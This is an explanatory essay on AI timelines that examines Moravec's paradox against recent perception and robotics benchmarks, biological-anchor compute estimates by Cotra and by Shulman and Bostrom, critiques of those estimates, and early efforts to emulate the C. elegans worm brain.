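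### From the age of an ability to an order of automation

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out that an ability's age alone can't explain how hard it is to engineer. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that evolution has highly refined an ability only if it is old and matters a great deal for survival and reproduction. Communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it, so selection for it stayed weak until human culture began to develop rapidly.

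Erdil expects machines to take over a task earlier if humans have been under less evolutionary pressure to do it well, and if machines can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. He suggests estimating the pressure from how much people's abilities differ after equal training. Strong selection for a skill should have brought nearly everyone close to the same level, so a large gap between typical people and the best is a sign that machines will learn the task early.

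By this reasoning, machines should be able to do the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and much of senior management. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should keep their work for longer because it takes unusual dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but they don't need that dexterity, so their jobs should be easier to automate.

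A reader objected that physical skill also varies enormously, citing Olympic gymnasts. Another replied that running is a better example because people have done it for so long. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. Giving an ordinary chess player 4.5 times as much thinking time wouldn't let them beat a champion. The reply is reasonable, but marathon times and chess results have no common scale, which makes Erdil's test hard to apply. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, he later described the essay as speculation.

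In its simplest form, the prediction is that machines will master reasoning first, and perception and dexterity last.

### Perception

The prediction about reasoning has held up well. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove or disprove since 1859. The evidence about perception is more mixed.

The most direct test is *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, whose questions were meant to be easy for people. They listed 23 basic abilities, such as following a rule, tracking an object's position and reading a chart, and wrote new questions for each. They kept the questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and added close variants of each to make sets of four. Four people attempted the original question in each set with only pen and paper or a plain notepad, typically taking a minute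 or two. Kelly and colleagues then removed sets that were ambiguous or too hard for people. That left 136 sets covering 20 of the abilities, and they gave each of the 544 questions to 18 models six times.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 58% of the questions included a picture. Even so, the models were about twice as likely, if not more, to give a wrong answer when there was a picture.

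Kelly and colleagues chose questions that people pass and models fail, which limits what the exam can show. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the same problem in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He objects that researchers have never properly tested the paradox, because they pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If we ignore those, the remaining tasks will be easy for one and hard for the other.

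Comparing the exam's question types is more informative. People did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while the models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The people answered a larger set of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

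The table gives the percentage of question sets that a model answered perfectly, meaning all four questions on four tries each.

| Model and reasoning effort | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low | 55.1% | 66.8% |

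More reasoning raised Gemini's score on mathematics by 42 points but its score on vision by only 3. This fits Moravec's idea that seeing is a different kind of skill from deliberate thought. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning for longer from that mistake won't help much.

But many of the visual questions test recent abilities. Reading text in pictures was among the models' weakest skills, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. Charts and drawn arrows are also recent inventions. Miscounting caused 23% of the wrong answers, and children learn exact counting beyond a few objects from other people. The largest group of errors, at 31%, came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and judging these is a better example of an ancient skill.

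Other tests from November 2026 also gave mixed results. In *HumanSightBench*, all eight models initially failed 16% of the questions on every try, including 62% of the counting questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) found few such failures. Of 518 questions that at least 85% of people got right, 261 were solved by all eleven strong models and only two were missed by nine or more. GPT-6 Astra beat people at some spatial judgements in *FlowBench* (2026), scoring 85.6% to their 71.3% on questions that depended on whether objects were within a certain distance.

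Most models are therefore less reliable at perception than at mathematics, but perception isn't clearly the last ability they will master. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by late November its successor had closed more than half the gap between Astra's score and a perfect score on the exam's visual questions.

### Hands and households

Robots are much further behind. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do without human control as of February. Robots already delivered food in several cities and picked items in warehouses with over 99% reliability. No robot had connected the cables inside a PC case, and the closest any had come to assembling flat-pack furniture was holding planks while a person drove the screws. Most robots were three to ten times slower than people.

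Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, a robot's ability to cope with objects and places it hasn't trained on. *π0.5* (2025), in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes its own system, also treats transfer as a bigger obstacle than agility or dexterity. In *X2Real* (2026), which tests robot software in simulation, one system's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% in unfamiliar conditions. Success rates for plugging in a charger and turning a screw were often near zero.

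Robots have improved since February. In September the company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had never been in, and they completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). In China, 100 household robots went into testing, and one served bread and microwaved chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment (Shen and Du, 2026, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). These results are impressive compared with hours spent picking up blocks, but Figure's robots still failed nearly half their trials, which would be unacceptable from a human cleaner.

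The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition, asks a simulated robot with two arms to do 100 household chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came ninth, which finished the whole chore in 27.3% of its attempts. The entry's main system, a neural network that learned from recordings of people operating the robot by remote control, scored 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished chores.

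GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot instead for 14 chores that the network did badly. Astra practised each chore in the simulator, compared its movements with the human recordings, and wrote notes for later attempts. It then scored 0.639 on those chores, compared with the network's 0.108, so a model known for reasoning did better than a system built specifically for movement.

However, Astra had a lot of help. The simulation paused while it thought, other software turned its goals into joint movements, and its depth measurements were accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Larchenko and colleagues had also picked these chores partly because Astra did better on them in trials. Even with this help, a typical attempt ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars. The result suggests that reasoning can make up for some missing physical skill, but not yet at a speed or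 price that would suit a household.

The older physical skills have also not proved harder to engineer in robots. Animals have moved about for more than 500 million years, whereas primates have had grasping hands for only a small part of that time. Yet robots travel more reliably than they handle objects, and humanoids can already sprint and box, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Wheels and maps make travelling easier for robots than it was for early animals, so the difficulties of engineering an ability may differ from those of evolving it.

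### Data, checks and money

Other explanations for the paradox don't involve evolution. One is that machines have far more text to learn from than records of movement. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person roughly 750 million hours to read. The BEHAVIOR Challenge supplied about 1,950 hours of demonstrations, as much experience as a baby who is awake for twelve hours a day gets in less than six months.

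Figure has come closest to testing this explanation. When it trained the same kind of system without its data on human behaviour, success in unfamiliar homes fell from 56% to 9%. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure is collecting much more of this data with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes. If more data keeps producing gains like this, a shortage of recordings may explain robots' lack of dexterity better than the hundreds of millions of years over which dexterity evolved.

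Being able to check results automatically also matters. A computer can verify a proof in Lean with very little computation, so a model can attempt a huge number of proofs and learn from the ones that work. Narayanan suspects that a lack of such checks is what limits AI in fields like law. But robots still do badly in the BEHAVIOR simulator, which also checks automatically whether a chore is finished. The difference may be how much computing time practice takes. When Larchenko and colleagues ran six simulators on one graphics processor, the simulators together ran only 11% faster than real time, whereas AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours.

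The effect of funding is harder to assess. Narayanan thinks the paradox mostly reflects what researchers have chosen to work on, and Moravec, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), counted only a few dozen small groups working on robots' awareness of space. But there is demand now. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. Investors also prefer fields that are already progressing, so spending may be low partly because the work is difficult.

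Language can't show which explanation is right, although people often cite it. It evolved recently and machines learned it early, as Moravec's explanation predicts. But text is also more plentiful than almost any other kind of data, so the data explanation predicts the same thing. Old abilities with plenty of data, and recent ones with little, are more useful cases because the two explanations make different predictions about them.

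| | Plenty of examples or cheap checks | Few examples and costly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old in evolution | Recognising objects in photographs: AI improved sharply from about 2012 | Handling unfamiliar objects: robots are unreliable |
| Recent in evolution | Mathematics and programming: AI is very strong | Designing useful research: AI falls short of good staff |

Machines don't always do better at abilities that evolved more recently. Object recognition is ancient, and people used to cite it as an example of Moravec's paradox, until neural networks running on graphics processors learned it from large collections of pictures. Judging what research is worth doing is a very recent ability, but METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

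Evolution may still explain why people need so little data. A child can learn to handle new objects quickly because much of the ability is inherited, while a machine without that inheritance needs far more practice. If so, we can use an ability's age to estimate roughly how much data engineers will need to make up for what evolution supplied, but when they replicate the ability will depend on how soon they can get that data.

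### What the order implies for dates

In 1991 Moravec expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals to arrive between 2000 and 2010. In 2000 he still expected robots that could do almost any simple chore by about 2010. He blamed the delay on slow computers and thought that 5 billion instructions a second would be enough. Robots have had much faster computers than that for years, so computer speed was not the only obstacle.

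He also noted that the memory of large computers had grown about as much every decade as the largest nervous systems had every hundred million years, and concluded that people were "re-evolving mind" ten million times faster than nature had. By treating one bit of memory as one neuron, he estimated that ordinary computers would match the human brain by about 2005, though he admitted that this pairing was arbitrary. The comparison shows that an impressive ratio between the speeds of engineering and evolution can be very little help in predicting when a machine will be able to do something.

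If human-level intelligence means only the ability to do work that people can do at a computer, the slow progress of robots is not a reason to expect a long wait. Visual errors would still count, since perception is a cognitive ability, but they are quickly becoming rarer in the best models. Most of the remaining uncertainty would then be about judgement on open-ended work, and how long ago an ability evolved is a poor guide to how long that judgement will take to engineer.

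If human-level intelligence includes physical skill, replicating it will probably take longer, though how much longer is unclear. On the 50 chores that appeared in both years of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, Larchenko and colleagues' network improved from 0.260 in 2025 to 0.371 in 2026. At that rate it would reach a perfect score in about 2032. But two results are far too few to establish a trend, and Astra raised the score on 14 hard chores by nearly five times that yearly gain in one step. Success in a simulator also may not carry over to real homes.

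A definition based on "virtually any cognitive task" may have to include physical skill. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each BEHAVIOR chore by remotely operating the same simulated robot, so its body was good enough for the work. The AI systems lacked the ability to control it, and controlling a robot through a screen is mental work.

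## How much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search

Some forecasters instead estimate how much computation evolution's search for intelligence took. Brains process information, so this is the number of operations a computer would need to imitate all the brains that natural selection tried out on the way to humans. If forecasters knew that number and how fast computers were improving, they could work out when engineers would be able to repeat the search. Engineers might find a method that needs less computation long before then, so the date would be a rough upper limit.

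### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search, to check whether computers would soon be fast enough to evolve intelligence. They left out bacteria and similar cells, of which about 5 × 10³⁰ are alive today, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. The estimate covers only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, which excludes most of the history of life.

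They also decided to count neurons instead of animals. A genetic algorithm can produce a new design almost for free, but it has to test each one, and testing a brain means letting it grow, learn and act. Most of the computation would therefore go into simulating neurons. The estimate has four steps:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons.
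2. Other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, might raise the total to 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect it. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.
3. To fit a billion years into a run of one year, the computer must simulate these neurons a billion times faster than they work in nature.
4. The cost of each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

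Multiplying these together gives the speed the computer needs:

FLOPS needed = 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × FLOPS per neuron

| Level of detail | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as single units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic model of its electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

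Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top agrees with their inputs, but the bottom looks like a mistake, since even the least demanding model they mention gives 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and the power of ordinary computers was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that rate it would take about 100 years to reach 10³¹ FLOPS, 120 years to reach 10³⁴ and almost 190 to reach 10⁴⁴. Buying more machines helps only a little. A million Nvidia B200 chips running at peak speed would still be more than a trillion times too slow for the least demanding model.

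Engineers could run a much more efficient search than evolution did. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites, and in dangerous environments it tended not to favour animals that learn slowly and live long. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. Engineers could avoid most of this waste by selecting directly for intelligence with a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

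That leaves almost every possibility open. With the lowest estimate of the computation needed to simulate a neuron and the highest estimate of how much computation a better search could save, a computer slower than a phone could evolve human-level intelligence in a year. Engineers have run genetic algorithms on much faster machines without getting anything like that, so either this combination of estimates is wrong or nobody has found the clever search it requires. With the highest estimate for neurons and the lowest for savings, the one-year run would need 10³⁹ FLOPS, which is far beyond any computer anyone knows how to build.

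### Cotra's anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, included estimates like this in a full forecast of transformative AI (TAI). She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knew, she considered six hypotheses, each with its own biological anchor, and gave each a probability.

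The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain performs while growing up. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because machines need much more data than people do; GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She still thought the result was probably too low. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, and if slightly larger runs could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for one.

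Her three neural-network anchors use the brain's speed instead. She assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOPS, ten times her estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training cost is then:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, and H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to learn how well an action turned out. The part in brackets is the number of examples a model with P parameters needs. Judging from existing networks, α was about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters would need about six times as many examples.

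Cotra was most uncertain about H, the time it takes to find out whether an action worked. In his first review of the report, *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compares a gambler at a slot machine, who learns the result in a second, with someone who starts a company and may have to wait ten years. H can be short if a model can learn to run a company from many small exercises. But if it has to run thousands of companies from beginning to end, H is measured in years and training takes about ten million times as much computation. Cotra therefore treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses.

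The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years, but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra gave a good reason to doubt this assumption. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so by the same logic a model that could learn a new video game quickly should have cost only about $2 million to train, but researchers had tried to build one and failed.

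The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. She put the start at 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time, she assumed, the typical animal was something like a nematode worm, with about 10²¹ alive at once and each performing 10,000 FLOPS:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Alexander's first review of Cotra's report gave her total correctly, but his second, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times too high. Shulman and Bostrom's estimates range from about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year. Their low estimate is close to Cotra's total partly by luck, since they counted each insect neuron at one operation per second and she counted each worm neuron at about thirty.

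| Hypothesis | What it measures | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed, with one parameter per byte of DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
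| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than evolution | No biological quantity | No estimate | 10% |

(The lifetime figure includes a correction for the fact that no company had already succeeded.)

Cotra had to decide how likely it was that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough to replicate human-level intelligence. Her best argument against this possibility compares evolution with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft. Training AlphaStar took less computation than all the animals on Earth perform in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like creatures, but its skill at StarCraft was clearly beyond that level. This is decent evidence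 that training is more efficient than natural selection at producing a particular skill, but weaker evidence about producing the ability to learn almost anything, which AlphaStar didn't have.

### From computation to dates

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run as large as the evolution anchor would have cost 10²⁴ dollars. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* summarises three trends that Cotra expected to make such a run affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the American economy.

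Over 30 years these trends multiply the effective compute of the largest training run by about 10¹³. Better algorithms contribute about 3.5 orders of magnitude, cheaper computation another 3.5 and higher spending 6. From a starting point of 10²³ FLOP in 2020, this growth is enough to pass the medium-horizon anchor before 2050. The forecast, averaged over all the hypotheses, gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even evolution's computation was too little.

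On its own, the evolution anchor reaches 50% only around 2090 and then levels off, because by then her model assumes that algorithms and chips have stopped improving and that spending grows only as fast as the economy. This anchor had little influence on the overall forecast. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

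In his first review he also tested how much the forecast depended on its other assumptions. He changed the weights, cut maximum spending to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the forecast look less sensitive to these assumptions than it was. Faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier, while lower spending and a slower fall in prices make it later, so changing them all at once hides how much each one matters.

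### Simulating the world the animals lived in

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that a rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people. He therefore finds the anchor a forceful argument, but thinks Cotra left out much of the computation required. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so a computer that simulates the neurons must also simulate the animal's surroundings. A program that learns Go must likewise keep track of the board as well as run its own network.

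He doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, and the British government was paying for a supercomputer of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS to predict the weather. If simulating the surroundings of each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms took as much computation as Minecraft, the surroundings would need 50 million times as much computation as the worms' neurons.

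One reply is that animals share their surroundings, so the environment need not be simulated separately for each one. Cotra estimates that simulating the neurons takes 10²⁵ FLOPS, and adding 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would barely alter an estimate this rough. Spread over the Earth's surface, that addition provides about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPS for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, which is more than Minecraft uses. But animals and objects would have to move between the squares, and Minecraft's metre-wide blocks are too coarse to represent the grains of soil around a millimetre-long nematode. A world without those grains might not select for the same traits.

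Another reply is that evolving minds may not need a realistic world. Cotra expects the environment to take much less computation than the agent, and Shulman and Bostrom think engineers would do better with artificial surroundings designed to reward reasoning. They may well be right. However, this gives up what made the anchor persuasive in the first place, which is that evolution is known to have worked once. Nobody has shown that a cheap game world can do the same. (Even an exact copy of the Earth might fail, since the selection effect prevents us from inferring that one attempt is usually enough.)

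*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection furthest. It argues that natural selection acts on whole organisms, so computation in a brain has no special status compared with what happens in the heart or the weather, and the true upper bound should include every molecule. It assumes one operation per atom per second and arrives at 10⁷⁰ FLOP. The inputs it lists multiply to about 10⁶⁰, but that is still 10¹⁹ times Cotra's figure. Almost all of those operations would simulate details like the exact path of a water molecule, which evolution could hardly have depended on.

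Sempere thinks most people should change their forecasts only slightly, by 0.1% to 10%, because the anchor has so little weight in Cotra's average. That seems right for her median. His objection is more serious for anyone who uses evolution as a guarantee that AI will arrive by some date, because the guarantee is only as reliable as the guess about the environment.

### Whether such estimates can give a date at all

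Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay consists mostly of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec, who compared the brain with hardware trends in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and projected human-level AI for about 2010.

Yudkowsky thinks this can't work because brains and machines use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. For example, nobody expects AGI to arrive on the day a computer can run on a brain's 20 watts. The relevant quantity is how much computation a machine needs with the methods people will actually have, and he thinks nobody can know that until they are close to building AGI. He also expected new methods to replace those of 2020, and AGI to come sooner than Cotra's median. He argued that people can sometimes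 tell that an invention will come eventually, but almost never get the date right until it is about two years away.

Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism addressed assumptions the report didn't make. In particular, Cotra was not predicting that people would build transformative AI by training one enormous network with the methods of 2020. Karnofsky saw the report as a way to bound the date of AI's arrival, as he put it in the title of another post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If brute force would probably work by a certain date, he reasoned, AI will probably exist by then, and a cleverer method would only bring it forward. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and he didn't think the report should change the minds of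 people who expected AI sooner for other reasons.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree less than it appears. Yudkowsky's claim that new methods will arrive unpredictably counts against a central estimate, but an upper bound could still hold. Karnofsky's defence, however, is weaker as a description of what Cotra did. According to Alexander's first review, she saw some reasons to treat the single large training run as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by making it her central estimate. She gave a 10% date and a 50% date, which readers naturally took as a forecast.

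Even as an upper bound, an estimate based on evolution assumes that brute force would succeed and that computation will keep growing until someone can afford enough of it. Alexander recounts that the blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model did little more than restate the second assumption, that if computers improve for long enough, they will eventually be able to do anything, including repeating the history of animal life. Alexander replies that working out when they will be able to do so is still useful, which is true if the assumed rate of improvement is roughly right.

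### How the forecast has done

The forecast went wrong on the growth rate. In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, and its projections for the next few years, with the growth assumed in Cotra's model and in a 2023 revision of it by Tom Davidson, who had earlier estimated AGI's chances from how long other research goals took. Alexander reports the results.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch AI's data |
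|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Computation used in the largest runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

About three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had included. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were impressively close, given how absurd a billion-dollar training run sounded in 2020.

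Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a network from 2012 halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system because it would be harder to improve than performance on a standard test, which many researchers could optimise for directly. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, and that it tends to be faster on harder ones, where researchers have not yet made the easy gains. So her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but removing it would have closed only part of the gap.

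The early post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra spent most of her effort on the amount of computation needed, an estimate that covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less on how fast computation would grow. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it gave each growth rate a single value instead of a range. Ranges would have shown how much the forecast date changes when algorithms improve faster, and might have given more probability to early dates. Alexander notes that the original forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now typical.

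Davidson's revision allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into that version, it gave 2030. Alexander thinks this reflects well on the method, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast that now looks prescient. But so far 2030 matches only what other people currently expect. Nobody has measured how much computation AGI requires, so the biological part of the model is still untested.

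Alexander seems mistaken in thinking that events have ruled out Cotra's short horizon. He reasons that AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours, yet AGI hasn't arrived. But her horizon is the time a model waits for feedback during training, and a model that learns from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks. If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since mid-2020, the largest runs are now equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is past the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ but short of the 10³¹ for a short-horizon network, which they would reach in about 2028. So the lifetime anchor, not the short horizon, has lost support, at least for anyone who thinks today's AI is not yet transformative.

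Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, but not about the reason, because Alexander sees no new method large enough to make the old measurements useless. The main candidate for such a method is letting models reason for longer before they answer, which improved them sharply from 2024. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say this is exactly the kind of change he meant. Either way, a growth rate based on training alone can't fully account for gains made after training.

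The starting point may also be uncertain. Cotra used Christiano's comparison of machines with their biological counterparts to judge how efficient machine learning was compared with the brain. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander repeats in *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of Christiano's examples have little to do with the algorithms of 2020, and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, it is unclear from which year to start subtracting algorithmic progress. At Cotra's own rate, a mistake of twenty years would change the requirement by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. The problem is smaller for the other inputs, such as how much data a network needs, because she took those from the networks of the time.

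### How long the same distance takes at different speeds

Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude, or roughly from 10²³ to 10³⁵ FLOP. With constant growth, the time needed is:

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(growth per year)

Growth of 3.6 times a year takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, to cover twelve orders of magnitude. Counting from 2020, that gives an arrival date of 2042. Growth of 10.7 times a year takes about 12 years, which moves the date to 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because her trends slow down, averaging only about 2.7 times a year over three decades. The same formula works for the estimates of evolution's search.

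| Target | FLOP | Years from 2020 at 3.6 times a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of Cotra's range | 10³⁵ | 22 | 12 |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |
| Evolution anchor, with a Minecraft-sized world for every worm | 5 × 10⁴⁸ | 46 | 25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 51 | 28 |
| One operation per atom per second | 10⁶⁰ | 67 | 36 |

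If growth continued at the faster rate, computation would reach even the evolution anchor in eleven years. Sempere's objection would then add less than a decade to the forecast, and computation would reach the highest estimate in the 2050s.

Growth that fast probably can't last that long, because the runs would become too expensive. The computation used in the largest runs has been growing by a factor of 3.6 a year. If that continues and the price of computation keeps halving every two and a half years, the cost of a run would rise from $1 million in 2020 to about $120 billion when effective compute reached 10³⁵ FLOP. That is still within the 1% of the American economy that Cotra allowed. A run that reached the evolution anchor would cost about $43 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

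The other sources of growth have limits too. A company can lengthen a training run from one month to twelve, but after that it has to wait longer for each new model. A comment on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that the price of computer memory has fallen much more slowly since 2010 than Cotra assumed the price of computation would. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, improved quickly at first but now take decades to double the speed of the code they produce. AI research could slow in the same way, or AI systems that do research could sustain its progress for longer, a possibility Davidson's revision tries to model.

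Better methods for training neural networks mostly wouldn't reduce the computation needed for a literal rerun of evolution, such as the work of simulating 10²¹ worms, though the faster column also assumes they would. Only growth in raw computation would count, and at 3.6 times a year it would take 32 years to reach the amount needed. Even if prices fell on schedule, the run would then cost about 10²⁰ dollars, around a million times what the world produces in a year. A saving of five orders of magnitude, the smallest that Shulman and Bostrom mention, would still leave the cost at about ten times the world's annual output. A saving of ten orders of magnitude would bring it to roughly $13 billion, which several companies could already afford.

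## How hard worms, flies and cells have been to copy

Engineers could avoid evolution's search by copying a brain it has already produced. A part-by-part copy of a human brain would be a machine with human-level intelligence, even if nobody understood how it worked. Nobody has done this for any animal, and people who expect a long wait for AGI often cite the failure to do it for a worm with 302 neurons.

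A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or lack it, as the brain did.

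### The worm

In 1986 John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It was the first connectome of any animal. They had spent more than a decade tracing neurons through electron microscope pictures with coloured pens, because their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't do the tracing. Computers soon stopped being the obstacle. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

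Several groups therefore tried to build a virtual worm. The table draws mainly on the history published by OpenWorm, the best known of these projects.

| Started | Project | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | NemaSys, Oregon | A body with every neuron, synapse and sense | Four papers on parts of the model |
| About 1998 | Perfect *C. elegans*, Tokyo | A comprehensive model | An initial report |
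| About 2004 | Virtual *C. elegans*, Hiroshima | A worm that backs away from a poke on the head | It did, but with invented connection strengths |
| 2011 | OpenWorm, volunteers in several countries | A complete open-source worm | Basic crawling |
| 2011 | Nemaload, MIT | A model based on recordings from living worms | Its founder left in 2012 |
| 2024 | BAAIWorm, China | A brain, body and surroundings that affect one another | 136 neurons and a zigzag crawl towards a chemical |

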